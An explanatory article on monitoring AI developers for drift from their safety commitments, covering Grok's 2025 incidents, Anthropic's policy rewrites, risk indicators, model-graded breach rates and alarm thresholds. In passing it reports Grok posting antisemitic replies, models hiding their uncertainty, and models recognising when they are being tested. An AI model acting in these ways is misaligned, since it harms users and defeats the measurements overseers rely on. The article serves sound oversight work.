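# Monitoring AI developers for drift from their safety commitments with indicators and thresholds

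## What compliance drift is and who watches for it

Companies that build large AI models publish commitments about how they will manage the risks. They promise to test new models for dangerous capabilities, keep certain filters and security measures running, and hold a chatbot to a stated standard of behaviour. Compliance drift is a gradual or unannounced departure from such a commitment, either in the developer's own practice or in the behaviour of a system it has released. The term has no settled definition in AI governance, and other writers on the problem use terms such as adherence, noncompliance or broken commitments. Monitoring for drift requires choosing measurable signs of it, setting the values at which a person must act, and checking whether the measurements are reliable.

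Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a well-documented case. It replies to posts on the social network X, and its replies depend partly on a system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before the user's message. In May 2025, Grok began to produce theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that someone had bypassed its review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In a statement that VentureBeat carried, the company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

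Less than eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of Grok, which added a set of old instructions to the chatbot's intended ones. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct"; another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. In the 16 hours the update was live, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", until xAI switched it off. The company then ran ablations (it removed parts of the instructions and compared the replies) to find the lines responsible, according to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI called the May incident unauthorised but described the July one as a fault in its own update, though some later accounts treat both as unauthorised.

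Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions so that the bot would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. xAI instead attributes the harm to lines added through code that the public could not see, but this explanation rests on an investigation that xAI ran alone.

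Engineers use the similar phrase "model drift" for a different problem, in which a model loses accuracy because its input data have changed. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's messages catches less of this year's spam because spammers have changed their wording. In Grok's case, the instructions changed overnight while the users of X stayed the same. Model drift can also lead to compliance drift. A filter against weapons questions may lose accuracy as attackers find new phrasings, so its developer no longer delivers the protection it promised. But a developer can also break a promise without any loss of accuracy, for instance by cancelling a test.

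### Four forms of drift

Compliance drift is most visible when a deployed model behaves differently from how its developer said it would, as Grok did in July. Outsiders can often catch this because they can use the product.

A safeguard can also weaken or cover less. Suppose a developer promises to run a classifier, a second model that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones, on all its traffic, but later exempts a new product because the classifier slows it down. Users of the older products would not notice the change. A developer can also narrow the written commitment itself. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard (AI Safety Level 3, one of the company's tiers of safeguards) has to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under state control. Anthropic widened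 the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, arguing in its changelog that the models concerned did not warrant protection against them.

A third form of drift is skipping, shortening or delaying a promised process, such as a test, a review or a report. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Its page of policy updates still lists these lapses, with its judgement that they posed minimal risk (Anthropic, 2026). A missing document counts as drift only if the developer had promised it. After xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, a critic quoted in Fortune (2025) could not tell which evaluations the company had run. Whether this was drift depends on what xAI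 had promised to publish.

Finally, the developer can rewrite the commitment itself. After a trivial delay of three days, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, on the ground that haste had lowered the quality of the tests. That reason may well be sound, but the change would also have reset an indicator counting days past the deadline to zero without any team working faster. Developers usually announce such rewrites, so "drift" is an imperfect word for them. They belong here because a series of small, public and individually reasonable edits can loosen a promise, and a monitor who compares practice only with the current text will miss all of them. The monitor therefore needs the old versions as well. Anthropic issued versions 3.0 to 3.4 of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and it keeps a changelog and an archive that allow the comparison.

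### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most disputed rewrite so far is of that same policy. Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 as a set of if-then rules. If a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. In the first version, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" whenever its models grew faster than its safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

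Anthropic dropped that general promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It now commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
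- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything. It moved several of the stricter protections from its old policy into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it added Risk Reports, which it will publish every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it explicitly says are not hard commitments.

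Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the company argues, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes this has not happened yet. An executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added a reason that concerns thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. Anthropic also cited slow government action and security requirements at the top levels that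 no company could meet alone.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some conclude no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund, two researchers writing for GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, have more mixed views in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They think the old pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would cause the same stir as a pause. They also point to a footnote that most readers had overlooked, which since the policy's second version had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The promise had always been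 conditional, and they think admitting this is better than keeping a rule the company would not follow.

The new wording makes Anthropic's promise harder for outsiders to test. Under the old wording, footnote aside, a dangerous model, a missing safeguard and continued training would together have been a breach. Now a breach depends on what Anthropic believes about its competitors, and the company admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, a statement that no observation could contradict. The rewrite loosened a promise about future models and, as Williams and Freund stress, did not change the safeguards already in force.

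### Where commitments come from

Safety frameworks such as the RSP are the most detailed source. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares their contents. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability. Nine define capability thresholds, nine state when or how often the company will run its evaluations, and eight give conditions for halting development, though that last count predates Anthropic's rewrite. It is easy to check whether an evaluation took place on time or a report appeared, but deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgement, as Anthropic's trouble with biology shows. Some laws now bind developers to the frameworks they publish, and xAI (2025) states that its latest framework complies with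 California's law.

These frameworks deal mostly with catastrophic risks, so they may not cover a chatbot that praises Hitler. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the August 2025 version of xAI's framework described no measures against unauthorised changes to the system prompt, although the company had experienced one three months before.

Model specs cover a model's ordinary behaviour by describing how its developer intends it to act. Chan found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published one. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, rules out sexual content involving minors in all circumstances. Outsiders can test whether a model follows a rule like that, which gives them what Chan calls behavioural evidence. He separates this from process evidence, meaning information about the steps a developer takes to make the model follow its spec, and outsiders depend on the developer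 for most of that. Behavioural evidence is also incomplete, because tests may miss the very long conversations in which safeguards weaken, and users may never know that a model has manipulated them. Chan doubts that readers can learn much from the difference between 95% and 98% adherence, and he warns that pressure to show good scores could tempt developers to write vaguer specs.

Voluntary pledges to governments cover more companies but in less detail. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more have joined since. Monitors can mainly check whether each company's framework exists. Comparing the twenty signatures with the twelve published frameworks already gives a crude indicator, and outside groups have built finer scores for how far companies kept their word. xAI made its May 2025 promises outside these three sources, in a post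 on X after an incident, so a monitor who worked only from formal documents would have missed them.

### Who sees which data

Several parties could notice drift, and they see very different things. The division below is approximate and varies between companies.

| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Product and research teams | Raw logs, prompts, code changes, test results | Independence from the product |
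| Internal risk and audit staff | Evaluation results, draft risk assessments, colleagues' reports of breaches | Whatever the product teams did not record |
| Board | Finished reports and summaries of breaches | The underlying records |
| Outside auditor | Documents and staff that the developer makes available | A free choice of what to inspect |
| Regulator | Legally required filings, answers to its questions | Continuous access to logs |
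| Public | Redacted reports, published prompts, the model's own answers | Traffic data, models in internal use |

Anthropic's policy shows how less information reaches people higher up in the company and outside it. Specialists draft the Risk Report, and separate internal reviewers criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report before it goes, with the internal criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board also gets a quarterly account of staff reports about possible breaches. Under version 3.0 of the policy, all staff with regular clearance were to see the unredacted report. Version 3.4 guarantees that access to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic explains that some of the material is too sensitive for a growing company to circulate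 so widely.

An outside reviewer must see the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic's own officers, its board or the trust judge the public version to be "significantly redacted". Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were good.

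Public authorities have less information than a developer's own staff. Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI submit their model specs to the EU's AI Office, but on Chan's reading they need to document adherence only for behaviours connected with large-scale "systemic" risks. In the United States, sixteen members of the Senate and House of Representatives wrote to Musk two weeks after the July posts (U.S. Senate, 2025). Among other things, they asked which checks on prompt changes xAI had actually put in place since May, information that any engineer on the Grok team could presumably have looked up.

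### Indicators, thresholds and the missing witness

Risk managers have terms for this kind of monitoring, which a restaurant kitchen can illustrate. Bacteria grow in food when a refrigerator is too warm, so the cook checks its temperature twice a day. The temperature is a key risk indicator (KRI), a measurable proxy for the level of a risk. The share of scheduled checks that the cook completes is a key control indicator (KCI), a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard is working. The restaurant sets a threshold in advance, say 5 °C, above which the cook must take a specified action. Escalation means telling the manager, who has the authority to throw the food away. For an AI developer, the KRI might be the share of sampled conversations in which a model helps with a forbidden request, and the KCI might be the share of all conversations that the safety classifier screens.

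The kitchen example also shows the weakness of such a scheme. The cook decides where in the refrigerator to put the thermometer, takes the reading and fills in the sheet that the health inspector will see. The inspector can at least bring a second thermometer, but an AI developer holds the logs, chooses the measure and writes the report, and outsiders have no way to measure most of what happens inside the company. Williams and Freund defend version 3.0 but complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also relay the company's argument that the old policy discouraged candour, because declaring that a threshold had been crossed would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Even an honest developer can make mistakes that outsiders have no means of catching, as Chan notes. The public knows about the three-day delay of 2024 because Anthropic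 reported it, and has no comparable way to learn of a delay that a developer overlooked or kept to itself.

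## Turning a commitment into a measurable indicator

Before anyone can check a developer's figures, the developer has to decide what to count. Most commitments are sentences, such as "the model refuses to help with weapons". A sentence like that doesn't specify how many failures would break the commitment, over what period or in which products. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a method for turning a feared harm into a pair of numbers, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management.

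### From a tolerable risk to two thresholds

The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. Ideally this combines probability, severity and time, for instance a chance of less than 1% per year of an attack that causes $500 million in damage. If nobody can measure the severity, the developer can describe the harm in words and put a number only on the probability. In aviation, the regulator sets the tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues would like regulators to set the tolerance for AI too. When they wrote, no developer had explicitly set one.

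The second step is to build a risk model. Analysts break the harm into a chain of events and estimate how likely each one is, surveying experts where they lack data. The developer derives its two indicators from this chain. The KRI is usually the AI model's score on a test of a dangerous skill, and its threshold is the score at which the feared scenario becomes realistic. The KCI measures the safeguard, and its threshold is the value the safeguard must meet once the model has crossed the KRI threshold.

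Some invented figures show how the pieces fit. Suppose the developer tolerates a 1% yearly chance of the $500 million cyberattack. Experts think there is a 50% chance in any year that a capable criminal group will try to use the model for one, and that a group with the model's full help would succeed 10% of the time. Let *s* be the chance that the group gets past the developer's safeguards. Then:

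yearly risk = 0.5 × *s* × 0.1 = 0.05*s*

The risk stays within 1% only if *s* is at most 0.2, so the KCI threshold is that safeguards defeat at least 80% of determined attempts. If a stronger model raises the group's chance of success from 10% to 25%, the safeguards have to defeat 92%. Choosing any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold therefore fixes the third. In practice developers have few safeguards to choose from, so Campos and colleagues expect them mostly to limit capability. If a developer cannot reach the required KCI value, Campos and colleagues want it to stop development until it can.

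Their own example, which they also label fictional, pairs a 60% score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, with the third of five security levels for protecting a model from theft. They admit nobody can yet establish such links with much confidence. The experts' estimates are the weak point. In the example above, if the criminal group is certain to try, rather than 50% likely, the required figure rises from 80% to 90%.

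The arithmetic is still useful for catching drift, because it leaves a record of why the threshold was set where it was. A manager who later wants to lower the 80% to 60% has to explain which estimate has changed. The record also shows which facts outside the company need monitoring. Criminals may become more willing to use AI tools even if the model stays the same, so Campos and colleagues want developers to monitor external key risk indicators (KRIs), such as the use of language models in cybercrime, alongside their own tests.

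### A promise written as a number

For example, an imaginary company that handles ten million conversations a week might turn the promise "our chatbot refuses to help users make explosives" into the following complete indicator.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Unit | One conversation |
| Breach | The chatbot gives at least one usable step towards making an explosive |
| Denominator | Conversations in which the user asks for such help |
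| Sampling frame | All consumer chat traffic, except from users who have opted out of data use |
| Grader | A language model with a written rule; staff recheck some of its verdicts |
| Reporting period | One week |
| Threshold | Breaches in more than 3% of requests |
| Owner | The head of safeguards, who must act if the figure passes 3% |

The choice of denominator matters most. Suppose a company has promised that its chatbot won't help people make explosives. In an ordinary week, 2,000 of its 10 million conversations include a request for such help, and the chatbot gives it in 40. The failure rate is 2% of these requests, or 4 per million conversations. Then a bombing makes the news and the number of requests doubles. The chatbot still helps with 2% of them, but the rate across all conversations rises to 8 per million. The 2% works as a key control indicator (KCI) because it measures how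 well the refusals hold up, while the rate per million is closer to a key risk indicator (KRI) because it measures how much dangerous help reaches the public. If the company published only the rate per million, its safeguard would appear to be failing when only the number of requests had changed.

Neither figure measures resistance to skilled attackers. Most of the 2,000 users presumably ask once, clumsily, and give up, so a 98% refusal rate among them does not show that the safeguards would defeat 80% of determined attempts. To test that, the company needs red-teaming, in which experts deliberately attack the system.

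The measured rate may be too low if the sampling frame excludes users who opt out of data use, because a person planning a crime has an obvious reason to opt out. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), for example, covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The frame may also exclude business customers who reach a model through their own software. A monitor should therefore ask what share of all traffic the frame contains, and whether that share has changed since the last report.

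Measuring rare breaches also requires a large sample. A random 200,000 of the ten million conversations would contain about 40 requests for explosives and, on average, less than one breach. The company would do better to pick out likely requests from all the traffic with a filter that takes little compute, and grade only those. But any request the filter misses would then be left out of both the numerator and the denominator, so staff also need to grade a random sample of the conversations it didn't pick out.

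A long reporting period can hide a short failure. Grok's faulty instructions of July 2025 were live for 16 hours. If a similar fault raised the imaginary chatbot's breach rate from 2% to 30% for 16 hours, the average for that week would be about 4.7%, well over the threshold, but the average for the quarter would be 2.2%. How far above the normal 2% to set the threshold depends on how much the rate varies from week to week.

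The owner is a named person because people tend not to take responsibility for a number assigned to a whole department. Campos and colleagues recommend a risk register, a running list of each risk's owner, KRIs and KCIs, and action plan with deadlines. They also want a separate executive to challenge the owners' decisions.

### What the published frameworks contain

Few companies have written anything so specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, turned the method of Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria and applied them to the twelve published safety frameworks. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard), and marked down discretionary phrases such as "may consider". Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The overall score is an average that weights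 four areas equally: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance of the whole process.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%. Quantitative thresholds were especially scarce. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative KRI thresholds, since most rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. None scored above 10% for quantitative thresholds on the safeguards of deployed models, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) may succeed. One of the rare numeric KRIs is OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, which is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for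 several months.

These scores measure the companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a careful company with a terse framework would score badly. Each score also depends on judgement, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to be meaningful. Several of the raters helped write the rating method, and SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. The rating covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite.

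The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, also publishes an AI Safety Index, whose 33 indicators in six domains cover much more than the frameworks. In a separate 2025 comparison of companies' frameworks, it too found mostly qualitative KRIs at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The two groups disagree about Meta. The Future of Life Institute found no KCIs to match the company's KRIs, while Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for stating how tightly it would restrict access to a model at each level of capability. A monitor will struggle to decide whether a company has crossed a control threshold if specialists cannot agree on whether its framework contains one.

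xAI is the main exception to the lack of numbers. Its August 2025 framework requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI connects neither number to a threat scenario or to a particular safeguard. Readers therefore cannot tell why the limit is 1 in 20 and not 1 in 200. A number of this kind is easy to check, but it has skipped the first two steps of the derivation.

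Most existing thresholds concern capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks abilities that could create new risks of severe harm, such as skill in biology and chemistry. Developers mainly test for these abilities before release, to find out what a model could do at its most capable. These tests are poor at detecting later drift because the system prompt, the filters and the list of exempt products can all change while the underlying model stays the same. Grok would presumably have scored the same on a biology test the day before its July update as the day after.

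Capabilities can also grow after release, as users find better prompts and connect the model to new tools, so repeating the tests is somewhat useful. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework set the testing interval in both months and added computing power, and Naver, a South Korean company, promised a test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. But Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks 10% or less for how often the company would test. Half of the twelve scored 10% or less for checking that safeguards continue to work, which is most directly relevant to drift.

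### Indicators for a system in use

Developers have no settled list of measures to use after release. NIST, the US government's standards institute, held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring deployed AI systems, and it reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods (NIST, 2026). The six indicators below cover most forms of compliance drift.

| Indicator | Calculation | What a worse figure may mean |
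|---|---|---|
| Breach rate | Share of sampled conversations in which the model breaks a given rule | The model, its instructions or its users have changed |
| Safeguard coverage | Conversations that the safeguard screens, divided by all conversations | Someone has exempted a product, or a filter has failed |
| Time to fix | Days from the first report of a fault to a confirmed repair | Staff have less time for safety work, or the faults are harder |
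| Overdue tests | Promised tests past their deadline, and how late they are | Releases are taking priority over testing |
| Exceptions granted | Waivers in force, and the age of each | Temporary exemptions are becoming permanent |
| Incidents | Confirmed harmful events, by severity | A safeguard has already failed |

Each of these indicators can mislead if it is poorly defined. Coverage stays at 100% if the developer exempts products from screening and also leaves them out of the total. The average time to fix a fault looks shorter if it includes only repaired faults, because the hardest ones are still open. The count of overdue tests should use the original deadline as well as the current one, in case the developer has extended it.

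Risk managers divide indicators into leading and lagging ones. A lagging indicator, such as a count of incidents, records failures that have already happened. A leading indicator changes before a failure, as the number of waivers may. Breach rate falls in between, because it lags the model's bad reply but leads any harm that a user goes on to cause with it. Lagging indicators are clearly connected to harm, but serious incidents are so rare that the count can stay at zero for years while safeguards decay. Leading indicators move more often, but a developer has to assume that they predict harm, and for AI there is little data to support that assumption. Campos and colleagues suggest using deployment to gather more, by tracking real incidents through a developer's logs. They also suggest setting some key risk indicator (KRI) thresholds directly on what happens after release, in case the original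 risk model was too optimistic.

Engineers of self-driving cars use a more exacting measure, the safety performance indicator (SPI), which comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020. The standard has manufacturers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. An SPI attaches a measurement and a threshold to one claim in that argument. Suppose a car's safety case depends on the claim that its sensors miss a pedestrian no more than once in a million encounters. If road data show three misses per million, the claim is false, and the argument no longer supports the conclusion that the car is safe, even if the car has never hit anyone. Engineers then have to fix the car or revise the argument.

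An ordinary performance figure lacks this connection. A chatbot's complaint rate might fall even as a key assumption about its safeguards fails, and no one would have a reason to revisit the decision to release it. In the cyberattack example above, the natural SPI is the share of determined attempts that the safeguards defeat, with a threshold of 80%, because the whole case for release depends on that share. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar rule. Stelling and colleagues report that, for models under its ASL-3 standard, the company had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk remained acceptable, and then review the system's performance regularly.

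### What developers publish from live use

OpenAI has published many safety scores, but most come from test questions. Its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) reported results for disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. OpenAI planned to update the hub periodically and still listed it among its transparency measures in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Newer results appear on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and their updates, including one dated 29 October 2026. That page has no time series of breach rates from live traffic.

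The scores in the system cards are a poor substitute for such a series. By August 2025, OpenAI's models passed its standard test of disallowed content almost perfectly, and OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that the test no longer gave a useful signal. The company moved to harder questions based on real conversations that its models had handled badly. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It added in an August 2026 update to that card that it runs these tests without its system-level safeguards to judge the model's own behaviour. A filter could therefore stop working without affecting the published figure. OpenAI says it continues to monitor the same categories after launch.

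Changes to the tests also break the series of scores. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's published health scores, which had come from a misconfigured test, and updated several of its alignment evaluations. It also ran Astra on the new versions and put the results in an appendix. To compare models across a change of test, a monitor needs one model's results on both the old and new versions.

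Some figures come from real use. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. This measures how often such conversations occur, but not how often the model handled them badly. Anthropic's transparency hub reports how many accounts the company has banned, a number that can rise because misuse is growing or because detection has improved.

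OpenAI's research on simulating deployment provides the closest thing to a public breach rate. Before releasing a model, researchers take recent conversations, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. They grade these replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, then measure the same rates in live traffic after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) covers four releases in the GPT-5 series. The researchers recorded their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they saw the outcome, but analysed the other three releases retrospectively. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, they might have predicted 15, or between 6 and 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

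This approach avoids the problem that models often recognise ordinary tests. GPT-5.2 labelled conventional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, but did so for only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The approach also gives a monitor a baseline. If a developer publishes a predicted rate at launch and the live rate is five times higher, either the prediction was wrong or the system has changed, and the developer owes an explanation in both cases.

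OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. The imaginary chatbot's explosives breaches, at 4 per million conversations, would probably be too rare. Still, the research shows that OpenAI can calculate live rates for 20 behaviours across several models, so it could publish such figures regularly, at least for the more common failures.

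### When a model does the grading

Developers use language models to grade conversations because there are too many for people to read. The grader receives a conversation and a written policy, and returns a verdict on whether the conversation complies. OpenAI used an automatic grader on its evaluations hub to check both that the model produced nothing unsafe and that it did not refuse harmless requests. The second check matters because a model that refused every request would have a breach rate of zero.

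Even a good grader can distort a low breach rate. Suppose the grader for the explosives promise finds 90% of true breaches (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of proper refusals. Among the week's 2,000 requests, it would flag 36 of the 40 real breaches and about 20 of the 1,960 refusals, so the company would report a rate of 2.8% when the true rate was 2%. If the company ran a grader with the same error rates over all ten million conversations, it would get about 100,000 false alarms along with the 36 real breaches, which is another reason to pick out the relevant requests first.

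A change in the grader can also look like a change in the model. A new version of the grader that wrongly flagged 2% of refusals would give a rate of 3.8% for the same conversations, which is above the 3% threshold. To tell the two apart, the developer has to keep old samples and regrade them with the new version. It also has to compare the grader's decisions with those of human judges, including on conversations the grader passed, because flagged conversations alone can't show how many violations it missed.

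*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), published on OpenAI's research blog, used a judge built on GPT-5 Thinking to grade replies in 19 categories, from self-harm to lying about the use of tools. It tested how well rates in a public collection of older conversations predicted rates in live ChatGPT traffic. When the judge was not shown the model's private reasoning, the average prediction error rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the model hides that it is unsure, because such doubts are hard to detect from the final answer alone.

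Sheahan and Carroll also worry that the OpenAI model they used as a judge to rank 15 models from four companies may favour replies that follow OpenAI's own policies. Repeating the exercise with a judge based on another model, o3, hardly changed the order. This rules out a quirk of one judge, but not a possible bias towards the company, because o3 is an OpenAI model too. The match between public and live data doesn't establish that the judge is accurate either, because the same judge graded both sets and would make many of the same mistakes in each. A comparison with human graders would settle the matter, but Sheahan and Carroll don't report one.

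### Regular reports on model specs

Chan proposes that developers routinely publish measurements like these. For every behaviour in its model spec, a developer would publish a test result in the system card or explain why it has none. After release, it would regularly report adherence in a document, an updated card or a live dashboard, and keep a list of serious violations with their causes and fixes. Chan also wants developers to describe the process behind the figures: the level of adherence they aim for, which decisions a bad result could trigger (such as withdrawing a model), and whether a particular employee is responsible. The response could vary with the rule, so sexual content involving minors might prompt an immediate investigation while poorly expressed uncertainty might not.

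He doubts adherence percentages because a low score can mean either that the developer made little effort or that the behaviour is hard to instil. Two developers' scores for the same behaviour also may not be comparable, since each chooses its own test. Stating the unit, denominator and grader, as in the explosives example, removes some of this uncertainty. If the test and grader stay fixed, a fall from 98% to 95% at one company would at least be a reason to look closer, even if 95% means little by itself. Tracking scores this way works best for flat prohibitions. Where a spec requires a model to balance honesty against kindness, graders may disagree about what counts as a breach, and the percentage then partly measures their disagreement.

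Pressure for good scores could lead to the vaguer specs that Chan fears. A model can clearly fail a test of "Never state a guess as a fact" but not of "communicate responsibly", so a developer that expects bad results has a reason to prefer the vaguer rule or leave the behaviour out of its spec. Chan adds that a developer might still work on an omitted behaviour internally and describe that work once it has succeeded.

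## Setting thresholds and telling drift from noise

The imaginary company's chatbot normally helped with 2% of requests for explosives, and the company set its alarm at 3%. An alarm set at 2.1% would have gone off by chance every few weeks, and staff would soon have learned to ignore it. With the alarm at 10%, the failure rate could have risen almost fivefold without anyone having to act.

### Normal range or tolerable risk

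One way to set a threshold is to place it just outside the indicator's normal range. To find that range, the developer records the indicator for several months while it believes the system is working properly. All the figures have to come from the same kind of sample and the same grader. A company with no history of its own could use a range from its peers, but only if they measure the same thing, and AI developers mostly choose their own tests. The method also misses problems that were present from the start. A chatbot that had always helped with 20% of requests for explosives would not set off an alarm if it continued at that rate.

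The other way to set a threshold is to work backwards from a tolerable level of risk, as in the earlier cyberattack example. Such a threshold has a clear meaning, but setting it requires a figure for every link between the indicator and the harm.

AI developers lack most of those figures. Catastrophic misuse is so rare that there are hardly any cases to count. A developer can see that a user received dangerous instructions, but usually can't see what the user did with them. Models are also replaced quickly, so by the time evidence about one has built up, customers are using its successor. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator, whose colour bands for power plants draw on both methods, has decades of operating records, and a bank learns every evening how much its traders lost that day.

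A developer can still use both methods. For example, its rough risk calculation might require a safeguard to defeat 80% of attacks, when the safeguard normally defeats 95%. A threshold just below 95% would then give early warning of a change, and a second threshold at 80% would show when the case for keeping the product on sale no longer holds. Errors in the experts' estimates do not affect the early warning, because it depends only on the developer's own records.

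### What a weekly sample can detect

Suppose the same company also promises that its chatbot won't cite sources that don't exist. Each week it grades a random sample of 10,000 conversations and finds 30 breaches on average. The count varies even if the chatbot stays the same, because each sample contains different conversations. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation (the usual measure of this variation) is roughly the square root of the average count, here about 5.5. The company will therefore find between 25 and 35 breaches in about two weeks out of three.

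Factories commonly set an alarm three standard deviations from the average, using a Shewhart chart. For the chatbot, that is 30 + 3 × 5.5, or about 46.4, so the alarm goes off at 47 breaches or more. If nothing has changed, the chance of reaching 47 in a given week is about 1 in 400, or roughly one false alarm every eight years.

The alarm detects large changes quickly. If the true average jumps to 45, each week has a 40% chance of reaching 47, and the company finds out in two to three weeks on average. But if the average rises only to 36, the weekly chance is 4.5% and the average delay is about 22 weeks, with a one in ten chance that the alarm still hasn't gone off after 50 weeks. For a company with ten million conversations a week, a rise from 30 to 36 in the sample means 6,000 extra conversations with invented sources every week, or about 130,000 on average before the alarm goes off.

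These figures depend on three assumptions: breaches are independent, their counts follow a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare events), and the grader's errors don't change. But a prompt that spreads on social media may produce dozens of similar breaches in the same week. If the true standard deviation were 8 instead of 5.5, the alarm at 47 would go off falsely about once a year. The company should therefore measure the scatter in its past counts and use the square root only as a starting point.

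The 3% threshold for explosives is reasonable by the same logic. The company expects 40 failures among 2,000 requests, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. A 3% failure rate would be 60 failures, slightly more than three standard deviations above the expected number.

A larger sample shortens the delay. With 40,000 conversations a week, the normal count is 120 and the three-standard-deviation alarm goes off at 153. The alarm would catch the same 20% rise in about four weeks instead of 22, with a similar rate of false alarms, but the grading would cost four times as much.

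### Adding up small excesses

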